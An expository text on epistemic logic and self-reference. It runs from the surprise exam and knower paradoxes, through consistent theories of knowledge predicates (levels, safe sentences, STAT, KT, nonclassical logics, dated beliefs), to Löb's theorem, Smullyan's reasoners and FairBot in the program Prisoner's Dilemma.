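Let A be the statement that the exam is on one of two days and that, whichever day it is, the students do not know this the evening before. Under A, this holds for the second day even though the students know by then that there was no exam on the first. Suppose K₁K₂A, meaning that the students know on the first evening that they will know A on the second.

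1. If K₂A and E₂ were both true, A would be true by factivity. So on the second evening the students would know ¬E₁ without knowing E₂. But they would also know E₁ ∨ E₂, from which they could infer E₂. So K₂A implies ¬E₂.
2. The students can work this out on the first evening. Since they know K₂A, they know ¬E₂.
3. They also know that whatever they will know is true, so they know A, and with it E₁ ∨ E₂. They infer E₁, so K₁E₁.
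4. By factivity, A and E₁ are true, and together they give ¬K₁E₁. This is a contradiction.

So K₁K₂A is false. The announcement can still be true, and the students can even know it on the first evening, but they cannot know then that they will still know it on the second. If the first day passes without an exam, the announcement reduces to "There will be an exam tomorrow, but you do not know that", and they can no longer know it, even though they have forgotten nothing.

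Some philosophers attribute the surprise exam paradox to the assumption that the students will remember the announcement, or to the principle that they know what they know. Chow describes a variant by Roy Sorensen that needs neither. Five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in a line in that order, and each sees only the backs of those ahead of him. The teacher puts a gold star on one back and silver stars on the other four, and announces that the student with the gold star must take an exam but will not know this until they break formation. If Eric had the gold star, he would see four silver stars and know it was his, so the students rule him out, then Don, and so on. This argument relies on what one student knows about another's knowledge at a single moment. An agent that relies on its own later knowledge is in the same position as Art when he relies on what Bob knows.

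None of this requires a sentence that refers to itself. Self-reference enters if "surprise" means that the students cannot *deduce* the date. We then have to specify what they may deduce it from. If they may use only the claim that there will be an exam, they can exclude the last day but not the day before it. To continue, they need the announcement to mean "you cannot deduce the date from this announcement". In arithmetic, Fitch constructed a sentence S of this kind for two days. It is equivalent to the claim that exactly one of the following holds:

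- E₁ is true, and S → E₁ is unprovable;
- E₂ is true, and (S ∧ ¬E₁) → E₂ is unprovable.

The students' argument is now a proof. If S is true and the exam is not on the first day, it must be on the second, so (S ∧ ¬E₁) → E₂ is provable. This rules out the second alternative, so S → E₁ is provable too. That rules out the first alternative, so S is false. Chow concludes that the students have misread the teacher. Their argument refutes only a self-referential announcement, but the exam on Wednesday confirms a weaker claim, such as that the exam will surprise them.

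Kritchman and Raz weaken the self-referring announcement in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010). In their version, the exam fails to be a surprise only if the students can prove the right day and cannot prove any other. On the last evening, the students can prove that the exam is the next day. To exclude that day, they must also prove that they could not prove a different one, which amounts to proving that their theory together with the announcement is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they cannot prove this within that combined theory unless it is inconsistent. The students' argument therefore fails at its first step, and the teacher can give the exam on any day but the last.

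A version that mentions knowledge is more destructive. In an announcement that Ghari discusses, the teacher tells the students that one of two things holds: either they know this very announcement to be false, or there will be a test tomorrow and they cannot learn of it from the announcement. In symbols, with E for the test,

D ↔ (K¬D ∨ (E ∧ ¬K(D → E))).

1. Suppose D. By factivity, K¬D is false, so E and ¬K(D → E) are both true.
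2. This proves D → E, so by necessitation K(D → E). But D implies ¬K(D → E). So D is false.
3. We have proved ¬D, so by necessitation K¬D. The equivalence then makes D true.

If we leave out the test, we get D ↔ K¬D, the sentence Kaplan and Montague used in 1960. Besides refuting the teacher, the contradiction shows that a theory with factivity and necessitation is inconsistent if it can form D.

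### Ann's beliefs about Bob's

In game theory, players reason about each other's beliefs, and Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler found a paradox that arises between two of them:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

To assume something, in their sense, is to have it as one's strongest belief. In terms of possible worlds, Bob assumes a sentence if the worlds he considers possible are exactly those where it is true.

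Yamada gives a formal version. Let D be true at a world w if, in every world that Ann considers possible at w, Bob considers w impossible. D formalizes "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", because she thinks he has ruled out the world they are actually in. Suppose that Ann and Bob both have consistent beliefs and that, at w, Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

1. Suppose D is true at w. Since Ann's beliefs are consistent, she considers at least one world v possible. At v, Bob assumes D, so he considers every world where D is true possible, including w. But by the definition of D, at v he considers w impossible.
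2. Suppose D is false at w. Then Ann considers some world v possible where Bob considers w possible. At v, Bob assumes D, so D is true in every world he considers possible, including w. This contradicts the supposition.

So there is no world in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D, although Bob can assume it. The same argument applies to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Bob believes that a third player assumes the corresponding sentence.

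"Bob assumes D" is equivalent to "Bob assumes D, and Ann does not believe that he does", so it is a Moore sentence for Ann in Yamada's broad sense. But the cause is different, because an ordinary Moore sentence is unbelievable only to an agent with positive introspection, while Ann cannot believe this one if her beliefs are consistent. Yamada traces the paradox to the kind of construction behind Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

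The paradox also depends on the word "assumes". If Bob merely believed D, he would not have to consider w possible in step 1, and Ann could consistently believe that he believed D. The usual operator languages have no symbol for assumption. They also cannot express the condition that defines D, because that condition refers back from Bob's beliefs to the particular world where Ann is. Hybrid logic, which adds names for worlds, can express this condition.

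## Ways to keep self-reference and consistency

Turning the knowledge predicate into an operator does not get rid of the paradoxes for good, so a designer who wants an expressive language has to give up something else. It could be part of the language, some of the principles about knowledge, classical logic, or the assumption that an agent holds all its beliefs at once. Three sentences help to compare the costs:

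- the ignorance sentence, "I do not know where the striped block is";
- the false-belief sentence, "some of my beliefs are false", or ∃x(Bx ∧ ¬True(x));
- the knower sentence β, which is equivalent to ¬Kβ.

If the ignorance sentence is read as a list of denials such as ¬KOn(striped, floor), it does not refer to itself, so a good repair should not change it.

The false-belief sentence ("at least one of the agent's beliefs is false") can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the agent believes it and can always swap φ for "φ is true". If the sentence were untrue, all the agent's beliefs would be true, including this one. So the sentence is true, and some other belief must be false. This is a contradiction if the agent's other beliefs are in fact all true.

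| Repair | Ignorance sentence | False-belief sentence | Knower sentence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of language | usable | only about lower-level beliefs | true, and knowable one level up | no belief about all of one's beliefs |
| Principles for safe sentences only | usable | only about simpler beliefs | the agent can state it, but no principle applies | no general reasoning about one's beliefs |
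| Knowledge as true belief | the agent can state it but never prove it | provable | provable, but not true | proof and truth come apart |
| Factivity through a truth predicate | usable | consistent for belief | neither provable nor refutable | omega-inconsistency |
| A third truth value | usable | sometimes has no truth value | has no truth value | some classical laws fail |
| Tolerated contradictions | usable | usable | both true and false | no ruling out of alternatives |
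| Dated beliefs | about the previous step | about earlier beliefs | settled one step late | no closure at any one step |

### Levels of language

Alfred Tarski avoided the liar paradox by letting a language describe truth only for a less expressive language below it. The same approach to knowledge uses a series of predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. The principles for each predicate cover only sentences in which every K has a lower number. For example, K₀ covers sentences about blocks, and K₁ also covers sentences about what the agent knows about blocks.

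The agent can then know at level 1 that it does not know where the striped block is. It can also believe at level 1 that some of its level-0 beliefs are false, and this belief is not about itself because it is at level 1. The diagonal lemma still provides a sentence β₀ equivalent to ¬K₀β₀, but β₀ contains K₀ and so falls outside the range of K₀. If K₀ holds only of sentences in its range, the agent does not know β₀ at level 0, so β₀ is true and the agent can know it at level 1.

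If a belief can only be about beliefs at lower levels, no belief can be about all of the agent's beliefs. Levels also fail when agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose Bill thinks that everything Sue believes about him is false, and Sue thinks that everything Bill believes about her is false. Each of these beliefs is about the other, so each would have to be at a higher level than the other. Saul Kripke raised this difficulty for truth in 1975. Gorbow adds that levels are hard to justify philosophically and hinder useful self-reference, such as his definition of common knowledge.

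### Limiting the principles to safe sentences

Another approach keeps a single K and the whole language, but applies factivity, closure and the other principles only to a safe set of sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that this works for sentences they called regular. We build these from formulas without K by using "not", "and" and "all", and by applying K to the name of a formula that is already regular, so K never applies to a variable. Montague's principles are consistent with Robinson's arithmetic Q if we limit them to regular sentences, and so are Thomason's.

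The ignorance sentence is regular, but the other two are not. Bolander finds the theorem too weak for his purposes because every regular sentence has a counterpart in an operator language, so a designer who relies on this theorem alone gains nothing by using a predicate.

In 1998, Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the theorem to some sentences that quantify over what an agent believes, such as "the system says only what it takes to be true". Their quantifiers range over whatever satisfies a new predicate P, which should pick out the sentences of the language. Bolander objects that no axiom requires anything to satisfy P. If nothing does, every generalization about what satisfies P is trivially true, and the new theorem follows almost immediately from the old one. He concedes that P has its intended meaning in the model that Morreau and Kraus construct. His objection therefore applies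 to the theorem as stated, and their construction may establish more.

Bolander's own first result, Theorem 6.9, is that all the standard principles, and even the stronger principle Kφ ↔ φ, are consistent when limited to grounded sentences. A sentence is grounded if K does not apply to a variable in it, except inside the name of another sentence. "Ole knows that Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz" is grounded, because the quantified part is inside a name.

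The proof uses the dependency graph, in which every endless path passes infinitely often from some Kφ to an ungrounded φ. If we cut these links, every path ends, and we can assign truth values from the bottom up.

But the sentence "Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz" is not grounded on its own. Ole can know it, but the theorem does not let us apply factivity to it or let Ole use closure to draw conclusions from it. We also cannot add the sentence to the safe set and repeat the proof, because a single ungrounded sentence brings a cycle back into the graph.

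Theorem 6.23 fills much of the gap by covering protected sentences, in which K may apply to a variable if the quantifier ranges only over regular sentences. Bolander uses it in a two-step repair of the robot's troublesome record "I know no sentence about the striped block".

1. He limits the record to objective sentences, meaning those that do not contain K. The record contains K, so it is no longer about itself. But "the striped block is on the floor or it is not" is objective and contains the block's name, and the robot knows it because it is a theorem of logic.
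2. He therefore limits the record further, to atomic sentences and their negations. It now means that the robot knows no such simple fact about the block, and it is protected.

A false-belief sentence limited to regular beliefs is also protected, as is the statement that a given regular sentence, such as "the Emperor is naked", is common knowledge. The knower sentence is unprotected because its quantifier picks out the sentence itself, which is not regular. The agent can state it, but none of the principles apply to it. In the models behind both theorems, the agent does not know β, so β is true, and the theory does not force the agent to follow the proof.

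In these models, K coincides with truth on all safe sentences, so the agent knows every safe truth and has no false safe beliefs. The theorems therefore show that an agent can reason about its ignorance or mistakes, but not that we can consistently add the claim that it is ignorant or mistaken. We can still add the ignorance sentence consistently, because regular sentences never quantify over what the agent knows. This lets us define K for them world by world, as for an operator, and use the model in which the robot cannot see the white block. The same method looks feasible for protected sentences, but Bolander does not carry it out.

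The safe set cannot be extended much further in the same way, because the theorem fails if the quantifiers in protected sentences range over grounded sentences instead of regular ones. Larger safe sets exist, and some are as large as possible, but Vann McGee proved in 1992 that a computer cannot list the axioms of any of these. A designer therefore has to choose a set that is large enough for the intended use.

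### Knowledge as true belief

Montague's quick proof needs factivity and necessitation for the same predicate. In a theory that he calls STAT, Perlis gives them to different predicates. Belief, Bel, means provability in the theory, so it obeys necessitation. Knowledge is true belief, so it obeys factivity:

Know(φ) ↔ Bel(φ) ∧ True(φ)

STAT also needs a consistent theory of truth. Perlis adapts a schema from Paul Gilmore and Kripke. His version makes True(φ) equivalent to φ\*, the formula we get by changing each "ψ is not true" in φ to "not-ψ is true". For the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", the schema implies only that the sentence is true if and only if its negation is. There is no contradiction if neither is true.

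Let the knower sentence κ be equivalent to ¬Know(κ). As in Montague's quick proof, factivity gives ¬Know(κ), and therefore κ. But necessitation now gives only Bel(κ), not Know(κ), so the agent believes κ without knowing it. Since knowledge is true belief in this theory, κ is not true, even though the theory proves it.

The agent has proved κ and believes it, but has also proved that κ is not true. If "false" means "not true", the false-belief sentence is now a theorem, with κ as an example. Perlis suggests that an agent can believe that some of its beliefs are false but cannot give an example, because it would drop any belief it saw to be false. This is plausible for beliefs about blocks, but κ is an exception.

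STAT does worse with the ignorance sentence. Suppose the robot proved that it does not know the striped block to be in any of its possible positions, and also proved that the block is in one of them. It would follow that, for at least one position, the robot does not believe that the block is there. Belief is provability, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so if there is any sentence that the robot does not believe, its theory is consistent. STAT would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The robot can therefore state that it does not know where the block is but can never believe it, and a planner needs this belief far more than it needs the knower sentence.

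### Possible worlds for a predicate

Volker Halbach, Hannes Leitgeb and Philip Welch asked in 2003 whether predicates can have possible-worlds models like those for operators. They kept the usual clause for when Kφ is true at a world, but required it to hold for all sentences of a language that can name its own sentences. Many accessibility relations between worlds make this impossible.

The knower sentence can be neither true nor false at a world that points only to itself, such as w3 in the robot's model. Two worlds that point only to each other cause the same problem for a sentence equivalent to "I do not know that I know this sentence". Two steps along the arrows lead back to the starting world, so this sentence would be true there exactly when it was false.

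The clause works if every path of arrows ends. At a last world, one with no outgoing arrows, Kφ is true for every φ. This settles what is true there, and we can work backwards to the other worlds. The knower sentence is false at a last world and true at any world that points to one. However, an agent at a last world believes everything, including contradictions. This suits some uses of □ for provability but poorly describes a robot's beliefs.

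For beliefs to be consistent, every world must have an arrow to at least one world. But then no assignment of truth values satisfies the clause, even if the arrows form an endless line without cycles. In 2014, Johannes Stern found a way to keep such arrows by adding a truth predicate and letting the meanings of both predicates change in stages.

### Gorbow's system of knowledge and truth

Gorbow adapts Stern's method to the knowledge of several agents. His system KT combines DCB, his theory of deductively closed belief, with a theory of truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987. Its central principles are:

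- Whatever an agent knows is true: K(s) → T(s) for every sentence s, where T is the truth predicate.
- Truth follows the structure of sentences. For example, ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not, and a general statement about numbers is true exactly when all its instances are.
- If KT proves φ, it also proves T(φ), and the reverse.
- If KT proves φ, it also proves that every agent knows φ.

Unlike in STAT, the agent knows all the theorems. The first principle expresses factivity in a single axiom that covers every sentence, including the knower sentence. However, it leads only to T(φ), whereas the usual schema leads to φ itself, and this difference is enough to stop the paradox.

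1. Suppose Kβ. By factivity, T(β).
2. KT proves that β is equivalent to ¬Kβ, so it also proves that this equivalence is true. Hence T(¬Kβ), and so "the agent knows β" is not true.
3. We supposed that the agent knows β and have concluded that "the agent knows β" is not true. To get a contradiction, we would have to move from Kβ to T(Kβ). But the rule that connects φ with T(φ) applies only to theorems, and Kβ is only a supposition.

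KT proves neither β nor ¬β. If it proved β, it would prove Kβ, and therefore ¬β. If it proved ¬β, it would prove Kβ, then T(β), and, by the rule for theorems, β. Either way, KT would be inconsistent. The agent can thus apply every principle of KT to the knower sentence without settling whether the sentence is true.

To prove that KT is consistent, Gorbow uses a revision semantics. At stage 0, the true sentences and the known sentences are just the theorems of DCB. We then work out which sentences hold at each possible world. At the next stage, T applies at each world to the sentences that held there, and K applies to those that held at every world the agent considers possible. We keep repeating these steps.

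For example, take only the worlds w1 and w2, which the robot cannot tell apart. At every stage, it does not know whether the white block is on the floor. The knower sentence never settles down:

| Stage | Does the robot know β? | Is β true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |

Each proof in KT uses finitely many axioms and rules. After enough stages of revision, everything the proof uses holds at every world from then on. No stage makes a contradiction true, so no proof can end in one.

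The ignorance sentence therefore causes no difficulty. The false-belief sentence is false if it is about knowledge, since whatever the agent knows is true. For belief, we can drop the factivity axiom and keep the rest of the construction. Yamada's model has two worlds that each point only to the other. If the white block is on the floor in just one of them, the agent is wrong about the block in both worlds and also believes that some of its beliefs are false. As before, it lacks positive introspection.

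Adding positive introspection in its usual form, Kφ → KKφ, makes KT inconsistent, again because of the knower sentence. Gorbow shows that a modified version is consistent with KT. In this version, an agent that knows that φ is true also knows that it knows φ. He supports the change with the example of an agent that knows 0 = 0 but doesn't know that s names this sentence. The agent knows s without knowing that s is true, so it doesn't know that it knows s.

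### An exception that no one can find

KT inherits a defect called omega-inconsistency from the Friedman–Sheard theory. A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves, for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks this property. Such a theory can still be consistent, because no single proof can go through all the numbers.

McGee showed in 1985 that theories of this kind have the defect. His argument uses a sentence γ and the list formed by repeatedly adding "it is true that" in front of it: γ₀ = γ, γ₁ = T(γ₀), γ₂ = T(γ₁), and so on. The diagonal lemma lets us choose γ so that it is equivalent to "some sentence on this list is not true".

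1. Suppose γ is false. Then every sentence on the list is true, including γ itself.
2. In particular, T(γ₁), T(γ₂) and all the later ones hold. Since γ₁ is T(γ₀), γ₂ is T(γ₁) and so on, it is true of each sentence on the list that it is true. By the principle for general statements, "every sentence on the list is true" is itself true. But this is equivalent to ¬γ.
3. So γ and ¬γ are both true, which the principle for negation excludes. Hence γ.
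4. The theory has now proved γ, so it proves T(γ₀). This is γ₁, so it also proves T(γ₁), and so on for each sentence on the list.

The theory proves that the list contains an untrue sentence, but it also proves that each particular sentence on the list is true. In the revision semantics, the list contains an untrue sentence at every stage, but the first such sentence changes from stage to stage. It is γ₀ at stage 0, γ₁ at stage 1, and γ₁₀₀ at stage 100.

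A robot that reasons in KT knows that at least one sentence on the list "γ", "I know γ", "I know that I know γ" and so on is not true. If it goes through the list to find the exception, it will prove that each sentence is true and never stop. Its theorems cannot all be true if its number variables range over only 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same happens with knowledge in place of truth if we add the principle that an agent who knows every numerical instance of a general statement also knows the general statement. The robot then knows that the list contains a sentence it does not know, but it can prove of each sentence that it does know it.

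The damage is limited because, as Gorbow shows, any finite part of KT has a model whose numbers are the ordinary natural numbers. Every proof uses only a finite part, so any theorem of arithmetic that mentions neither truth nor knowledge is correct. If the robot proves in KT that a program will halt, the program will halt. It should be more careful with a proof that a search for something "not true" or "not known" will succeed.

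The same argument explains why Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch could not let every world have an arrow to some world. If every world had one, K would satisfy all the principles the argument uses. Their models contain only ordinary numbers, so a sentence like γ would need an ordinary number as an exception, and none exists. KT avoids this problem because no single stage has to satisfy all of its theorems.

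### Changing the logic

A designer can also keep the principles about knowledge and weaken the logic. Bolander mentions Manfred Kerber's many-valued logic and Graham Priest's paraconsistent logic as options, but he prefers to keep classical logic.

In the simplest many-valued logics, a sentence can be true, false or undefined. The negation of an undefined sentence is undefined. A conjunction is false if either half is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undefined. If β is undefined, so is ¬Kβ, so the two have the same value without contradiction. Ordinary sentences about blocks, including the ignorance sentence, keep their usual truth values. The false-belief sentence is true if the agent definitely has a false belief. It is undefined if the agent believes it and all the agent's other beliefs are true.

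However, the agent loses some laws of logic. "β or not β" is undefined, and so is "if β, then β" if we read "if" as in classical logic. The agent also does not know β but cannot truly say so, because ¬Kβ would then be true, and so would β. Adding a word for "undefined" does not help, because we can then form a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is either undefined or not known", which would be true if it were undefined.

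A paraconsistent logic allows β to be both true and false without letting everything follow from a contradiction. The agent can state and reason about all three sentences, but we have to give up one of the steps in the classical proof that a contradiction implies everything. The usual choice is the step from "φ or ψ" and "not φ" to ψ. This step fails when φ is both true and false and ψ is only false, because "φ or ψ" and "not φ" then both count as true.

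A robot needs this step all the time. For example, it knows that the striped block is on the floor or on the white block, sees that the striped block is not on the floor, and looks on the white one. Priest and others have proposed allowing the step by default, unless something suggests that φ is contradictory. The robot can then find the block, but it may have to withdraw conclusions when it discovers a contradiction, so its reasoning is no longer simple deduction.

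### Dating beliefs

Perlis blames the neglect of time for the trouble with "I have only two beliefs", and explains the paradoxes similarly. An agent can only look back at the beliefs it had a moment ago, but most logics of belief don't distinguish between these times. In STAT, for example, Bel describes what follows from a fixed set of axioms, so if the robot learns something new, Bel still describes what it could prove before.

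Perlis therefore distinguishes static theories from dynamic ones, in which general principles about belief survive when the agent learns something new. The belief "I do not believe φ" should disappear once the agent believes φ, but closure should remain. His dynamic theories of 1988 do not represent time in the language, but active logic, which he later developed with colleagues, does. At each step the agent has a finite list of beliefs, and its rules produce the next list from the current one.

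Suppose that at step 4 the robot has no belief about the position of the striped block. At step 5, it searches its list of beliefs from step 4 and concludes that it did not know the position then. In the same way, it can conclude that some of its beliefs at step 4 were false. This new belief is not on the step 4 list, so it is not about itself.

The knower sentence also needs a date. If "I do not believe this sentence at step 5" is not on the list at step 5, the robot can look back at step 6, see that it was missing, and correctly accept it. With "I did not believe this sentence one step ago", the robot accepts the sentence at one step, rejects it at the next, and so on. This is the same alternation as in Gorbow's revisions, but here it happens in the robot's actual beliefs.

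Attaching dates to beliefs does not help with "I will never believe this sentence". By looking back, the robot can confirm only that it has not believed the sentence so far. If it ever concludes that the sentence is true, it is wrong. If it assumes that all its future conclusions will be true, it can reason like Mr X that it will never believe the sentence, and so come to believe it. The robot must therefore do without this assumption.

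Attaching times to beliefs also means giving up closure under logical consequence at any one step. The robot can believe φ and φ → ψ without yet believing ψ. It can also believe both φ and ¬φ until a later step, when it notices the conflict and has to decide which to drop. A designer who wants to predict what the robot will believe when it has to act must therefore work out how far its reasoning will have got by then, as well as what follows from its beliefs.

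## Löb's theorem and beliefs that make themselves true

The knower sentence is equivalent to the claim that the agent does not know it. In 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite kind of sentence, one equivalent to the claim that it is provable. His question, inspired by Gödel's theorems, was whether such a sentence is provable. Both answers look coherent, because the sentence would be true if it were provable and false if it were not, and no theory has to prove a falsehood. Martin Löb published the answer in 1955, showing that such a sentence is always provable.

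Löb's theorem is more general. Let □φ mean "I can prove φ", where "I" is an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of some theory containing arithmetic. It states that if the theory proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. The agent can therefore prove an instance of its own soundness schema, □φ → φ, only when it can already prove φ. For example, it cannot prove "if I can prove that the striped block is on the floor, then it is there" unless it can prove that the block is there. The same limit makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

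### The proof

The proof uses necessitation, closure and positive introspection, with □ in place of K, and does not need factivity. The three principles it uses all hold for provability in Peano arithmetic (PA), which adds mathematical induction to Robinson's Q. Positive introspection holds because PA can check a proof line by line, so whenever a proof exists, PA can prove that it exists.

Suppose the theory proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence p equivalent to "if the theory proves p, then φ".

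1. p ↔ (□p → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(p → (□p → φ)), from 1 by necessitation.
3. □p → □(□p → φ), from 2 by closure.
4. □p → (□□p → □φ), from 3 by closure.
5. □p → □□p, by positive introspection.
6. □p → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. □p → φ, from 6 and the assumption.
8. p, from 1 and 7.
9. □p, from 8 by necessitation.
10. φ, from 7 and 9.

If p were instead "if this sentence is true, then φ", a similar argument would prove any φ, which is Curry's paradox. The argument with provability avoids this paradox because a theory cannot in general infer φ from □φ, so line 7 needs the assumption.

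Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves ⊥, so no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Such a theory also cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable, since this would imply its consistency.

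We can add the consistency of PA as an axiom. The resulting theory, PA+1, proves that PA is consistent but not that PA+1 is.

### Solving self-referential sentences

Provability logic, or GL for Gödel and Löb, has necessitation, closure and one further axiom, which is Löb's theorem in symbols:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

Positive introspection follows from the axioms of GL. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved that GL contains exactly the modal principles that PA can prove about its own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that provability in a fixed theory has an unproblematic meaning, unlike knowledge or necessity. We can prove whether a principle such as positive introspection holds for provability, without relying on intuitions about knowledge.

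A single possible-worlds model is enough for formulas without letters such as p and q. Its worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with an arrow from each world to every lower-numbered one. □φ is true at a world when φ is true at all lower-numbered worlds. No world comes before 0, so □φ is true there for every φ, even ⊥. GL proves such a formula exactly when it is true at every world. The formula is true of PA, though perhaps not provable in it, when it is true at every world from some number up. The formula ¬□⊥ is false at world 0 and true at all the others, so it is true but unprovable.

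The ladder also shows why self-reference is harmless in GL. Suppose every p in a formula A(p) is inside a □, and we want p to be equivalent to A(p). The value of A(p) on a rung depends on p only at lower rungs, so we can fill in the values of p from the bottom, and there is only one way to do it. The fixed-point theorem states this for GL in general. There is always a formula H that does not contain p and satisfies

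⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H),

where ⊡φ stands for φ ∧ □φ. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes the theorem as an explicit procedure for finding such equivalents. Any sentence of this kind that refers to itself therefore has an equivalent that does not.

| Condition on p | Plain reading | Solution H |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | "I cannot prove this sentence" | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | "I can prove this sentence" | ⊤, any truth of logic |
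| p ↔ (□p → q) | "If I can prove this sentence, then q" | □q → q |

To check the first solution, we substitute ¬□⊥ for p and show that □⊥ is equivalent to □¬□⊥. A theory that proves a contradiction proves everything, including ¬□⊥, so □⊥ implies □¬□⊥. The converse, □¬□⊥ → □⊥, is Löb's axiom with ⊥ for φ. So the knower sentence, with provability in place of knowledge, is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent. The sentence is true and unprovable, and there is no paradox, because PA does not prove □φ → φ for every φ.

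The second case answers Henkin's question. PA proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem it proves p.

The third condition is the one from the proof of Löb's theorem. Let H be □q → q, so that □H is □(□q → q). Löb's axiom says that □(□q → q) implies □q, and the converse follows by closure, so □H is equivalent to □q. Hence □H → q is equivalent to □q → q, which is H. The strange sentence in the proof is therefore equivalent to an instance of the soundness schema.

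### A cure that works if you believe in it

Raymond Smullyan applied the theorem to people. In a case modelled on his puzzles, a patient on the island of knights and knaves is considering a cure. She believes that if she comes to believe the cure will work, it will. A native says to her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the cure will work." Let p be "the native is a knight" and q be "the cure will work". Since knights tell the truth and knaves lie, p is equivalent to Bp → q. The patient reasons as follows.

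1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me, Bp → q.
2. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, Bp.
3. So I will believe that the cure will work, and then it will. Therefore, if I come to believe that he is a knight, the cure will work.
4. But that is exactly what he said. So he is a knight.
5. Now I believe that he is a knight. By step 3, the cure will work.

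She has no medical evidence and started with no opinion about whether the cure would work. If she is right about the power of confidence, her new belief is true because she holds it, but otherwise she may have reasoned her way to a false belief.

The argument works equally well for bad outcomes. A student may believe both "if I come to believe that I will pass, I will pass" and "if I come to believe that I will fail, I will fail". Both are plausible, and for an anxious student both may be true. But if the student reasons about each as the patient does, he will believe both that he will pass and that he will fail.

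*Forever Undecided*, Smullyan's 1987 book of such puzzles, stresses that the listener's abilities matter. Nothing follows if the visitor is deaf, or finds the native's remark interesting and walks away without thinking about it. Smullyan therefore sorts reasoners into types:

- Type 1 believes every truth of propositional logic, and her beliefs satisfy closure.
- Type 2 also believes that her beliefs satisfy closure.
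- Type 3 also has positive introspection.
- Type 4 also believes that she has positive introspection.

Löb's theorem holds for every type 4 reasoner who is reflective, meaning that for every q she believes some equivalence of the form p ↔ (Bp → q).

Gödel's theorem also applies to these reasoners. If a reflective reasoner of type 4 believes that her beliefs are consistent, they become inconsistent. *Forever Undecided* defines a stable reasoner as one who never believes that she believes something without actually believing it. If a reflective reasoner of type 4 believes she is stable, she accepts BBq → Bq for every q. By Löb's theorem, she then believes Bq for every q. If she really is stable, she believes every q.

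### Which premises real believers meet

Real believers do not satisfy closure in general, but the patient needs only a few short inferences. She could still hold all the beliefs in the argument and never put them together, though this is unlikely once someone explains the argument to her.

Step 2 depends on positive introspection, and people do overlook their own beliefs. Yamada's model of two worlds that point only to each other shows that this premise is necessary. The cure fails in both worlds, and the native is a knight only in the first. In neither world does the patient believe that the cure will work, so "if I believe that it will work, it will" is true in both. She believes that the native is a knight only in the second world, so his statement is true in the first and false in the second, as it should be. The patient therefore believes both of her premises but does not believe that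 the cure will work. Closure and necessitation hold, as in every possible-worlds model, but she lacks positive introspection. In the second world, she believes that the native is a knight but does not believe that she believes it.

Necessitation supplies the patient's beliefs about her own reasoning, which steps 1 to 3 require. She must not only be introspective but also believe that she is. For example, if we add a third world with arrows to both of the others, the patient there believes whatever is true in both of those worlds, and she also believes that she believes it. So she has positive introspection there, but she does not believe that she has it, because it fails in one of the worlds she considers possible. She is of type 3, not type 4, and she still does not believe that the cure will work.

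A sensible patient who notices that a native's remark has persuaded her of a medical fact can instead doubt that every islander is a knight or a knave. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA cannot doubt the corresponding equivalence, because it is a theorem of arithmetic.

The standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy all three premises, and they become inconsistent if we add self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach traces this to Löb's theorem. A KD45 agent believes that it never believes a contradiction, so it believes one. An S5 agent knows Kφ → φ for every φ, so it knows every φ. Ahrenbach concludes that we must drop one of the axioms but is unwilling to drop the factivity of knowledge.

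### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Löb's theorem can also determine what a program does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In the 1980s, economists described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a copy with one extra space. A program that runs its opponent to see what it will do avoids this problem, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

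Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if one exists, and defects otherwise. The search has no time limit, so this FairBot is a formula of arithmetic that no computer could run. If PA proves no falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot plays as follows against three opponents.

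- **DefectBot**, which always defects. The sentence "DefectBot cooperates" is false, so it has no proof, and FairBot defects.
- **CooperateBot**, which always cooperates. PA can prove this from its code, so FairBot cooperates.
- **FairBot itself.** Let s be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If s has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can verify this from FairBot's code, so it proves □s → s. By Löb's theorem it proves s, and both copies cooperate.

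Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection by showing that a proof of cooperation exists. Without the theorem, mutual defection also looks coherent, just as it seems possible that Henkin's sentence is unprovable. If no proof existed, both copies would defect and neither would have made a mistake.

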